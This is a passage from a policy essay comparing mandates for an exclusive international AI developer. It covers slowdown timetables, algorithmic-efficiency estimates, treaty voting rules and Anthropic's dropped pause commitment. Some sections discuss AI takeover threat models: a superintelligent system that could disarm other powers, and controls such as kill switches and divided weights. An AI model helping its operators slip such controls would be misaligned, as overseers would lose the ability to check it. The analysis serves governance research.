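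These timetables differ because MacAskill and MIRI's researchers disagree about when time is most useful. MacAskill thinks a month is most useful late in development, when researchers can study very capable systems and get help from them. MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone would recognise the right moment to stop, so they want the time before those systems exist.

### Plan A

The most detailed timetable is in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, though its plan has no exclusive developer. The group calls the scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. The United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Life still changes quickly, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work.

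In the plan quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), "multiple companies across multiple countries" would scale up slowly under a verified deal. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. The plan lists concentrated power among the dangers that a slower timetable should reduce. A single developer would concentrate power further, which may be part of why the plan keeps several companies.

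Several companies are harder to slow down than one, and much of the criticism of Plan A concerns this difficulty. Plan A would require companies to publish their research ideas, partly because a company gains less from a discovery that its rivals can use at once. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open publication is how AI advanced so quickly, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading new methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases. According to someone who had interviewed a co-author for a podcast, that co-author conceded that the slowdown would have to come mostly from regulation rather than transparency.

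Another critic doubted that regulators would recognize advances in time, and guessed that regulation of this kind could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its model "smoother", and European and American companies copying the method before American officials work out that it also makes models more capable.

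An exclusive developer would avoid much of this trouble. It could tell its staff not to use a method, and no lawful competitor at the frontier would already be using it. It could also keep dangerous methods secret.

The critic suggested dismantling the chip industry instead. He estimated that if governments destroyed many of the existing AI chips, the factories and the machines that equip them, a collapse of the deal would lead to 10 to 20 years of rebuilding rather than an immediate race. One of the plan's authors answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else had any. The critic replied that hidden chips would probably wear out in about five years and that spies would probably find the project. Another reply was that a deal is worth less if nobody uses the time to improve AI or to do useful work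 with it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that in the scenario, America makes only good choices, while other countries act as they naturally would, including by trying to thwart it. Plan A's date of 2040 is therefore closer to what a very well-run slowdown might achieve than to what a typical one would.

### Why a slow pace has a time limit

Every one of these plans has to cope with better algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, and used it to estimate how quickly training methods improve. They assumed that

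C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods.

To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, in three generations of its Llama series. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year's better methods therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

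At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^26 in a year and 2.8 × 10^25 in two. A ten-week training run that needs 160,000 Nvidia H100s now would need about 4,400 in two years, which would be much easier to hide.

The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because k comes from only three families of models. The plausible range is from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues got ninefold a year, with a range of threefold to fortyfold, when they instead followed the models with the best methods, whether or not those were the most capable. The table shows what some of these rates would mean.

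| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in two years for today's 10^27 FLOP model | Time for efficiency to double | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^27 | Never | Never |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^26 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 months | 3.9 years |
| 9 times | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 50 times | 4 × 10^23 | 2.1 months | 1.8 years |

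The last column matters most for MAGIC, which would let outsiders train with up to 10^24 FLOP. At the central estimate, outsiders could legally match today's 10^27 FLOP model in less than four years. The members could keep lowering the limit to offset this, but after about two and a half years it would have to be 10^22 FLOP, which 16 chips can reach in a week. Inspectors would then have to watch universities and small companies as well as giant data centres.

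None of these trends can continue for 20 years. If efficiency rose sixfold each year for that long, a single H100 could train today's 10^27 FLOP model in less than a thousandth of a second. But even if efficiency only doubled each year, the same model would need about 10^21 FLOP after 20 years, which those 16 chips could perform in less than a day. *A Narrow Path* therefore can't reach its 20 years by policing large data centres alone. Its plan would also have to slow the research or take away most of the chips.

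A treaty would probably slow the research. Past progress came when companies had more computing power every year and could test new ideas at scale. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says a rogue group might make slower progress under a halt because it could lack the resources for experiments, the remaining ideas could be harder to find, and the best methods could stay secret. A participant in the Plan A discussion claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, limits on chips would also limit discoveries, but MIRI's researchers still treat the connection as an open question. They also ask whether blocking access to compute might push people to look harder for efficient methods.

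The same arithmetic limits how long MacAskill's project could pause. Suppose it stopped completely while a rival with the same methods kept making them six times more efficient each year on a fixed number of chips. A threefold lead in compute would last about seven months and a tenfold lead about fifteen. Either lead would allow the few-month pauses he wants, but not a research programme lasting years. He also considers a less likely scenario in which efficiency improves by five orders of magnitude in a year. A tenfold lead would then last about ten weeks.

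### Whether progress has become faster

The sixfold estimate predates the models of 2026, and there is some evidence that progress has since sped up. In November, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

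The faster rate would make a big difference to limits like those Pachocki proposed. Moving from 0.70 to 0.68, the range where he expects further transformative abilities, would take eleven months at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one.

This doesn't show that training methods are now improving seven times as fast, because a model's loss also falls when its developer uses more compute, and OpenAI may have done that at the same time. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that most of the jump came from delayed research. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research in a few months. Mowshowitz notes that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits that explanation. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about a measurement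 artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

Broader measures do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report, reports that two capability indexes kept to their earlier trends, and that METR has suggested this might be because models differ in how well they use additional output. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on one of these, the Epoch Capabilities Index, had already begun to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

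For a treaty, the safest assumption is that sixfold is a reasonable planning figure but that the true rate can change within months. gw's explanation is still cause for concern, because if two years of held-back progress can arrive in half a year at one company, something similar could happen to an exclusive developer when a gate opens after a long wait.

### When reviews set the pace

Under a gated mandate, the developer would also improve its own methods. The central estimate is that its effective compute on fixed hardware would double in about 4.6 months and quadruple in about 9.3. If the board took a year over each review, the reviews would take longer than the research, and their length would determine how fast AI advanced.

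The next table shows how long a tenfold rise in effective compute would take if the developer bought no more chips, research into better methods continued during each review, and training took no time.

| Length of each review | Gate at every doubling | Gate at every fourfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 15 months | 15 months |
| 3 months | 17 months | 15 months |
| 12 months | 41 months | 21 months |

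Three-month reviews would barely slow the developer, because it would have needed most of that time to find better methods anyway. Year-long reviews at every doubling would limit its growth to about twofold a year. Outsiders whose methods still improved sixfold a year would then gain on it by a factor of three each year. If the developer began with a thousand times as much compute, the outsiders would catch up in a little over six years.

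Long reviews also give a developer time to find better ways to train. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays Anthropic's warning that companies stuck at a limit on pretraining could use the time this way, and a sole developer would do the same. After a year's wait, it would have methods good enough for a sixfold jump, so a board that had just approved one doubling would have to make sure that the next run stopped at the following gate instead of passing it.

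A limit on pretraining would not slow all capability gains. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A developer could therefore make its models much more capable without any visible change in pretraining loss.

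It is better to keep reviews short by starting them early and paying for enough reviewers than by giving the board a deadline after which the gate opens automatically. Such a deadline would reward a developer for handing over its evidence late, so the gate should stay closed for as long as the evidence is missing.

### The costs of waiting and of hurrying

Developing AI slowly does harm by delaying its benefits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still concludes that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. A reader at Astral Codex Ten complained that Plan A would delay the best available answer to problems such as falling fertility and productivity. Another reader replied that AI could also bring extreme concentrations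 of power, even without a takeover.

They would need to agree on whether a delay reduces the risk of extinction enough to justify the lives lost while waiting. As a rough calculation, suppose that stronger AI would save 10 million lives a year, an invented but generous figure. With about eight billion people alive, a one-year delay would lose as many lives, on average, as a 0.125 percent chance of extinction. To break even, a ten-year delay like Plan A's would have to reduce the risk by 1.25 percentage points, the 20-year delay in *A Narrow Path* by 2.5 points, and a 100-year delay by 12.5 points.

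On these figures, someone who puts the total risk at 1% could not justify waiting more than eight years, even if the wait removed all of the risk. MIRI's researchers think the present course will probably lead to extinction, so for them a wait of several decades would be a small sacrifice if it prevented that. Counting future generations would make the case for waiting much stronger. The calculation also assumes that people receive nothing during the wait, although they would have existing models and new narrow systems.

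But something that happens during the delay has to reduce the risk. A safety-only mandate is the most exposed to the possibility that nothing will, because it postpones nearly all the benefits of stronger general systems and its institute might spend ten years without learning how to align one. Member countries would also have to stay committed through several changes of government. MIRI says a halt needs to be sturdier than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left after three years.

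If a long halt collapsed, the renewed rush would be more dangerous than before. Even threefold yearly gains would compound to a factor of about 59,000 over ten years, so the first large run after the collapse could be far more capable than anything people had studied. This is the best argument for moving slowly instead of stopping. A gated developer would adopt new methods in small steps, and its staff would gain some experience with each level of capability before moving to the next. Its members would also see progress, which should make them more patient. But the argument works only if people can contain the systems at each step. If they can't, the gated developer would reach the dangerous level sooner than the safety-only institute.

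Under a benefit mandate, delay looks most like failure, because the developer exists to deliver benefits. It could ease the pressure by distributing what existing models can already do, which would give many countries years of improvement. If the ban on rivals holds, MacAskill's acceleration would bring forward the most dangerous period to make room for pauses that the developer could have taken anyway. If some rivals evade the ban, the larger training runs would give the developer some extra months, and the members should decide beforehand how it would use them.

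## What would make each mandate legitimate, and who could change it?

Whoever set the developer's pace would set it for the whole world, including countries that never joined the treaty. A company can lead the field without permission because others are free to compete with it, but an exclusive developer would lead because governments had forbidden everyone else to try. Its founders would therefore owe people a reason to accept the ban.

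### Grounds for a monopoly

Defenders of an exclusive developer could appeal to consent if the people affected, or governments that speak for them, had agreed to the arrangement. They could appeal to fair procedure if those people had a say in the developer's decisions and some way to challenge them. Or they could appeal to good results if the monopoly left people safer or better off than they would otherwise be.

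Under a safety-only mandate, other countries would have little to fear from the developer itself. They would mainly have to accept the ban, and so give up the medicines and growth that stronger AI might bring. In return they would get research findings, but a state could use most of those without joining. Many governments might therefore see little reason to resist the treaty or to sign it. The developer's best claim to legitimacy would be its results, and that claim would weaken with each year that alignment research made no progress.

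A gated developer would impose a risk on everyone. Its members could accept that risk for their own citizens, but their consent would not be enough because a catastrophe would also harm people in other countries. Good results could not make up for the missing consent in time, because people would learn whether a step was safe only after the developer had taken it. The developer's legitimacy would have to come mostly from fair procedure, with outsiders as well as members helping to decide how much risk it could take. Brundage similarly thinks a project building superhuman AI should answer to all of humanity, because everyone is exposed to the danger.

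A benefit developer would have the strongest claim to legitimacy based on results if it delivered what it promised. It would also gain the most economic and political power, and countries' consent to it would be the least free. Under the Intelsat for AGI plan, a country that rejected the ban would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought warns that if the United States built AGI alone, countries left out would at worst risk "total disempowerment". A government that signed for these reasons would have had little choice. Sharing benefits would make fair procedure more important, because countries that came to depend on the developer would find it harder to leave.

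### Could the developer become a world government?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how a successful AI project might end up ruling. If the project can align its AI, somebody must decide what goals and limits to write into the AI's constitution, and what the AI should do where the constitution is unclear. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board. If the AI quickly led to superintelligence, the board would control a system that might be able to automate 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. The board could still give power back, for instance by handing the weights to political leaders, but that would be its own choice.

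An exclusive developer would start with part of this power, because the treaty would already forbid rivals. Whether it gained the rest would depend on how fast AI improves, how long rapid improvement lasts and how much of it the project can achieve without outside help. Forethought calls the scenario speculative and describes another in which bottlenecks slow AI progress and competitors soon catch up, but it still thinks nobody can rule out a very fast and concentrated intelligence explosion.

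A private company would be the easiest developer to stop, since its government has far more force and could take it over. A single government's project would be harder to stop, though other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply chipmaking equipment. A consortium could be the hardest to check from outside, because it might include the whole chip supply chain and fewer powerful countries would be left to oppose it.

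Forethought prefers a consortium anyway, because its members could check one another. Each would fear losing power to the rest, so they would probably demand safeguards. If one government became authoritarian, the others could resist it. But if every major power joined an exclusive developer, nearly all the protection would have to come from its internal rules.

Brundage accepts that a badly designed joint project could make the concentration of power much worse, so he proposes centralising the capability while spreading control over it. CERN already does this for particle physics. Governments do something similar with electricity companies, requiring them to meet public obligations such as wide access because they tend towards monopoly. In his AI project, governments and the public would help write the rules for how models behave, and higher-stakes decisions would need approval from more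 parties. It would be clear who could change a model's goals. If the project's leaders lied about this, Brundage wants staff to be able to expose them quickly, and wants those leaders replaced if necessary.

His examples show that one organisation can run a facility on behalf of many. They are less reassuring about superintelligence, because an electricity company cannot use its product to overpower its regulator. Members of an AI developer would need physical controls as well as votes, such as the kill switches and divided weights in MacAskill's plan. They would need to test these controls before the developer trained a system that could help its operators ignore the members. Intelsat for AGI is meant to build such a system, though a safety-only developer might never do so.

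### Voting in Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's plan would allocate votes by equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founding members would share 15%, and 10% would go to countries in good standing. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to later buyers. Forethought describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a fairly small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

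Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the shares, could make them alone, and the other holders combined could not outvote it on any decision.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include which company develops the AI, what limits to place on its constitution, when to deploy a model or release its weights, which non-members are in good standing, and how to amend the treaty. The United States and the other founders would together hold 67% of the shares. If every share carried a vote, that would be a third of a percentage point more than they need, so one founder with an average holding of 1.9% could block a decision the others supported, unless countries outside the founding group made up the difference.

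However, companies can buy equity without getting voting rights, and the draft treaty does not specify whether their shares still count towards the total. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares did not count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make any major decision alone. The same could happen on the first day, before the project had sold any of the 23%, if unsold shares did not count.

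The 10% for countries in good standing is also unclear. The draft lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits of membership, which suggests that non-members would receive profits but no votes. The table shows the possible results.

| Shares counted in the vote | Total | US share of the vote | Could the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52% | No |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | No |
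| All except the 23% for later buyers | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

Other countries could restore the check by buying some of the 23% themselves. To bring the United States below two-thirds, they would need to buy just over one percentage point in the third row of the table and more than 11 points in the last row.

MacAskill's main text has a better safeguard because it also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to any major decision. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of at least five others, however many votes it had, and any four founders could block a proposal. The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the vote share.

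Omitting the founders' rule may be an oversight, but it would remove the only check that does not depend on who buys the shares. MacAskill wants limits on the AI's constitution so that the AI is not loyal to any single country. Without the rule, a United States with 67.5% of the votes could drop those limits by itself. It could also declare a rival not in good standing, or amend the treaty to change the project's purpose. A final treaty should restore the rule and state that it covers amendments, which the main text does not include in its examples of major decisions.

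Smaller countries would have little influence over everyday decisions either. MacAskill's board of governors would include only countries that had provided more than 1% of the investment. If the eight other founders split their 15% according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would probably fall short of that threshold. Countries in good standing invest nothing, so they would have no seat.

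The smaller founders would have the most bargaining power before they signed. MacAskill suggests that a group of democratic countries form a coalition before negotiating with the United States. They could threaten to withhold the lithography machines that chipmakers need, or to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. These threats would be harder to make after signing, because the treaty would give the United States a secure supply of chips. The coalition should therefore insist on the founders' rule during the first negotiations.

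### A democratic coalition or the United Nations

Forethought concedes that a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than a coalition of democracies. It would also be more likely to include China, whose absence could lead to a race or a conflict. Forethought prefers the coalition because the United States is more likely to agree to it, the coalition would make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments, and vetoes in the UN Security Council could not block its work.

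In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought expects most of the gain in moral diversity to come from avoiding autocracy. Replacing a single ruler with a government that represents 100 million people increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more.

This is a good argument for a coalition over a dictator, but it does not justify the coalition to people outside it. The nine founding countries have about 760 million inhabitants, less than a tenth of the world's population. Everyone else would face the same danger from a failed model without a vote on whether to train it. Counting orders of magnitude makes their exclusion look like a small loss only because it measures the variety of views in the project, not the number of people excluded.

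Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. The difference is a reason to worry about giving every government equal control. But the survey asked people about their own country, and their answers do not show how its delegates would vote on a safety milestone.

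There is no obviously fair way to count votes worldwide. If each country had one vote, people in about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. If each person had one vote, a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Forethought favours fixed, weighted votes, but admits that the weights could eventually become very disproportionate.

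International bodies have tried many other voting rules. Posner notes in *Voting rules in international organizations* that some weight their members' votes, some allow vetoes and some divide voters into chambers that vote separately. In a paper with the same title, Posner and Al Sykes find all the major systems unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of designing a system that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests.

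A gated developer could work well with two voting chambers, one for the founders and one for all other countries that accepted the ban. Routine decisions would need approval only from the founders, but both chambers would have to approve the level of acceptable risk and any change to the mandate. The United States would have less power than MacAskill proposes, so it might refuse to join. It would still have far more control than under a UN-led project, and other countries would have a reason to help enforce the ban.

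MAGIC separates membership from access in another way. Hausenloy and colleagues want broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research. Researchers would have to pass the security checks, have expertise and be free of conflicts of interest, and MAGIC would try to recruit them from many countries. It would operate in a neutral place such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

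A country can obey a ban without seeing the most powerful model, so the split makes sense for security. But the MAGIC proposal specifies who may enter the laboratory without giving a voting rule for deciding what the laboratory does, even though it promises that countries otherwise left behind can "meaningfully influence" AI's direction. A member that could neither see the research nor vote on whether to continue it would have to trust MAGIC's judgement. Countries that accept the moratorium should have a vote on the mandate even if none of their citizens has a security clearance.

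### How one mandate could turn into another

Brundage and Hausenloy et al. both plan for the developer to begin with safety, then build stronger systems and eventually distribute them or their benefits. The treaty would authorise all these stages in advance, so the members would not have to renegotiate it at each one.

That convenience gives much power to whoever decides that a stage is complete. MAGIC could move to general-purpose systems once its existing ones are "deemed to be sufficiently safe", but the proposal does not specify who would make that judgement. A majority of a small board might turn a safety institute into the builder of the world's most powerful AI without amending the treaty. Brundage also leaves open which decisions would need consensus and which would need only a majority.

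The stages in his plan overlap, so the project could drift from safety into capability research without any one step looking like a change of mandate. A treaty could prevent this by requiring members to vote before the developer uses more than a set share of its computing power for capability research.

A mandate can also drift in the other direction. If a gated developer set a milestone that nobody knew how to meet, it would in practice become a safety-only institute, even though its members never voted for a permanent halt. Brundage asks how to wind the project down gracefully if it fails, but does not propose a method.

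The Intelsat for AGI treaty is interim, so it has a planned point of change. Forethought argues that people will design better permanent institutions after more thought and with help from AGI. The original Intelsat began with an interim agreement that its members renegotiated. But members of an AGI project would renegotiate when its technology was most powerful, and perhaps when the United States needed its partners least. The draft does not specify what would happen if the talks failed. If the old terms continued, the countries that benefited from them would have little reason to compromise. A rule that paused the training of stronger models until the members agreed would give all of them a reason to reach agreement.

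### Anthropic's pause commitment

An organisation that can rewrite its own safety limits can remove one, as Anthropic did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set capability thresholds and matched them with safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment.

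Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a single company might find the safeguards for higher levels impossible to implement. Anthropic cited RAND, which judged its own top security level, the one Brundage wants in place before scaling, to be "currently not possible".

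Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) emphasises that if one developer paused while its competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore divided the policy into steps it plans to take alone and recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also promises to delay when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its model is safe and Anthropic cannot yet match them. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

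Anthropic weakened its original commitment before removing it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how the escape clause grew. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this when any developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

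The timing of the 2026 rewrite also shows how a developer can move a limit just as it is about to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on this risk voluntarily, so the timing does not show that it was trying to avoid the duty.

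Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but on balance they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave a commitment in place that it would not follow. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards and added regular risk reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company.

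A monopoly would remove Anthropic's main reason for the change, because an exclusive developer would normally have a clear lead, one of the situations in which Anthropic still promises to wait. Other reasons would remain, since test results could be just as ambiguous and some safeguards just as hard to build. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A gated developer would have the same incentive.

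Who can change the policy matters just as much. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post replied that nobody has committed to a pause if they can change the commitment at any time. That is slightly overstated, because breaking a public promise damages a company's reputation. But that did not stop Anthropic from changing its promise, and a developer with no competitors would have even less reason to fear losing customers over a broken one.

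### Rules that would make revision harder

An international developer could allow only its members, not its staff, to amend the mandate. The members might still be tempted to loosen a limit, so the details of the amendment rule would matter.

| Amendment rule | Who could loosen a limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's board decides, much as at Anthropic | The developer | The limit lasts only as long as the board wants it |
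| Two-thirds of votes weighted by equity, as in the Intelsat for AGI draft | Possibly the US alone | The result depends on which shares count |
| The same, plus two-thirds of founders, as in MacAskill's main text | The US with at least five other founders | Most of the world has no say |
| Separate approval by founders and by other countries that accept the ban | Both groups together | Either group can demand unrelated concessions |
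| Unanimity | All members together | One country can block a necessary change |

The treaty should make it easy to tighten a limit and hard to loosen one. Members will have to lower a compute limit as training methods improve, and a unanimity rule could let one country keep it too high. Revisions can also improve oversight. Anthropic lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and one of them gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve external reviewers.

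The treaty could also delay any loosening until, say, two years after the vote, so that members could not lower a milestone for a model that had already reached the gate. The delay could be dangerous if a secret project was catching up, so members would probably want an emergency exception. Anthropic's escape clause shows how such an exception can grow. The treaty should define the emergency narrowly, require both groups of countries to confirm it, and make the exception expire unless they renew it.

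Each mandate would need its strictest amendment rule for a different change. Under a safety-only mandate, that rule should apply to letting the developer train stronger models, because this would expose everyone to a new risk. Both groups of countries should have to agree, and national parliaments should ratify the decision, much as American states ratify amendments to the US Constitution. A gated developer would already have permission to train stronger models, so the strictest rule should apply to changing its milestones. If the developer met a milestone that had not been changed, opening the gate would not need another treaty vote.

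Under a benefit mandate, the strictest rule should protect the recipients. Company law often lets a class of shareholders vote separately on changes to their rights. Countries in good standing could have a similar vote on any cut to their profits or access. MacAskill's draft includes no such protection, although under his plan, they would give up their own frontier projects in return for these benefits.

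A strict amendment rule cannot make an unworkable limit last. If a milestone required a proof that nobody could produce, members who wanted stronger AI might reinterpret it or leave the treaty. Leaving would be easiest for the United States, which under MacAskill's plan would have half of the project's computing power on its territory. The other founders could make leaving harder by keeping control of equipment that American chip supplies depend on, and by agreeing in advance to stop exporting it to any member that left to train a forbidden model.
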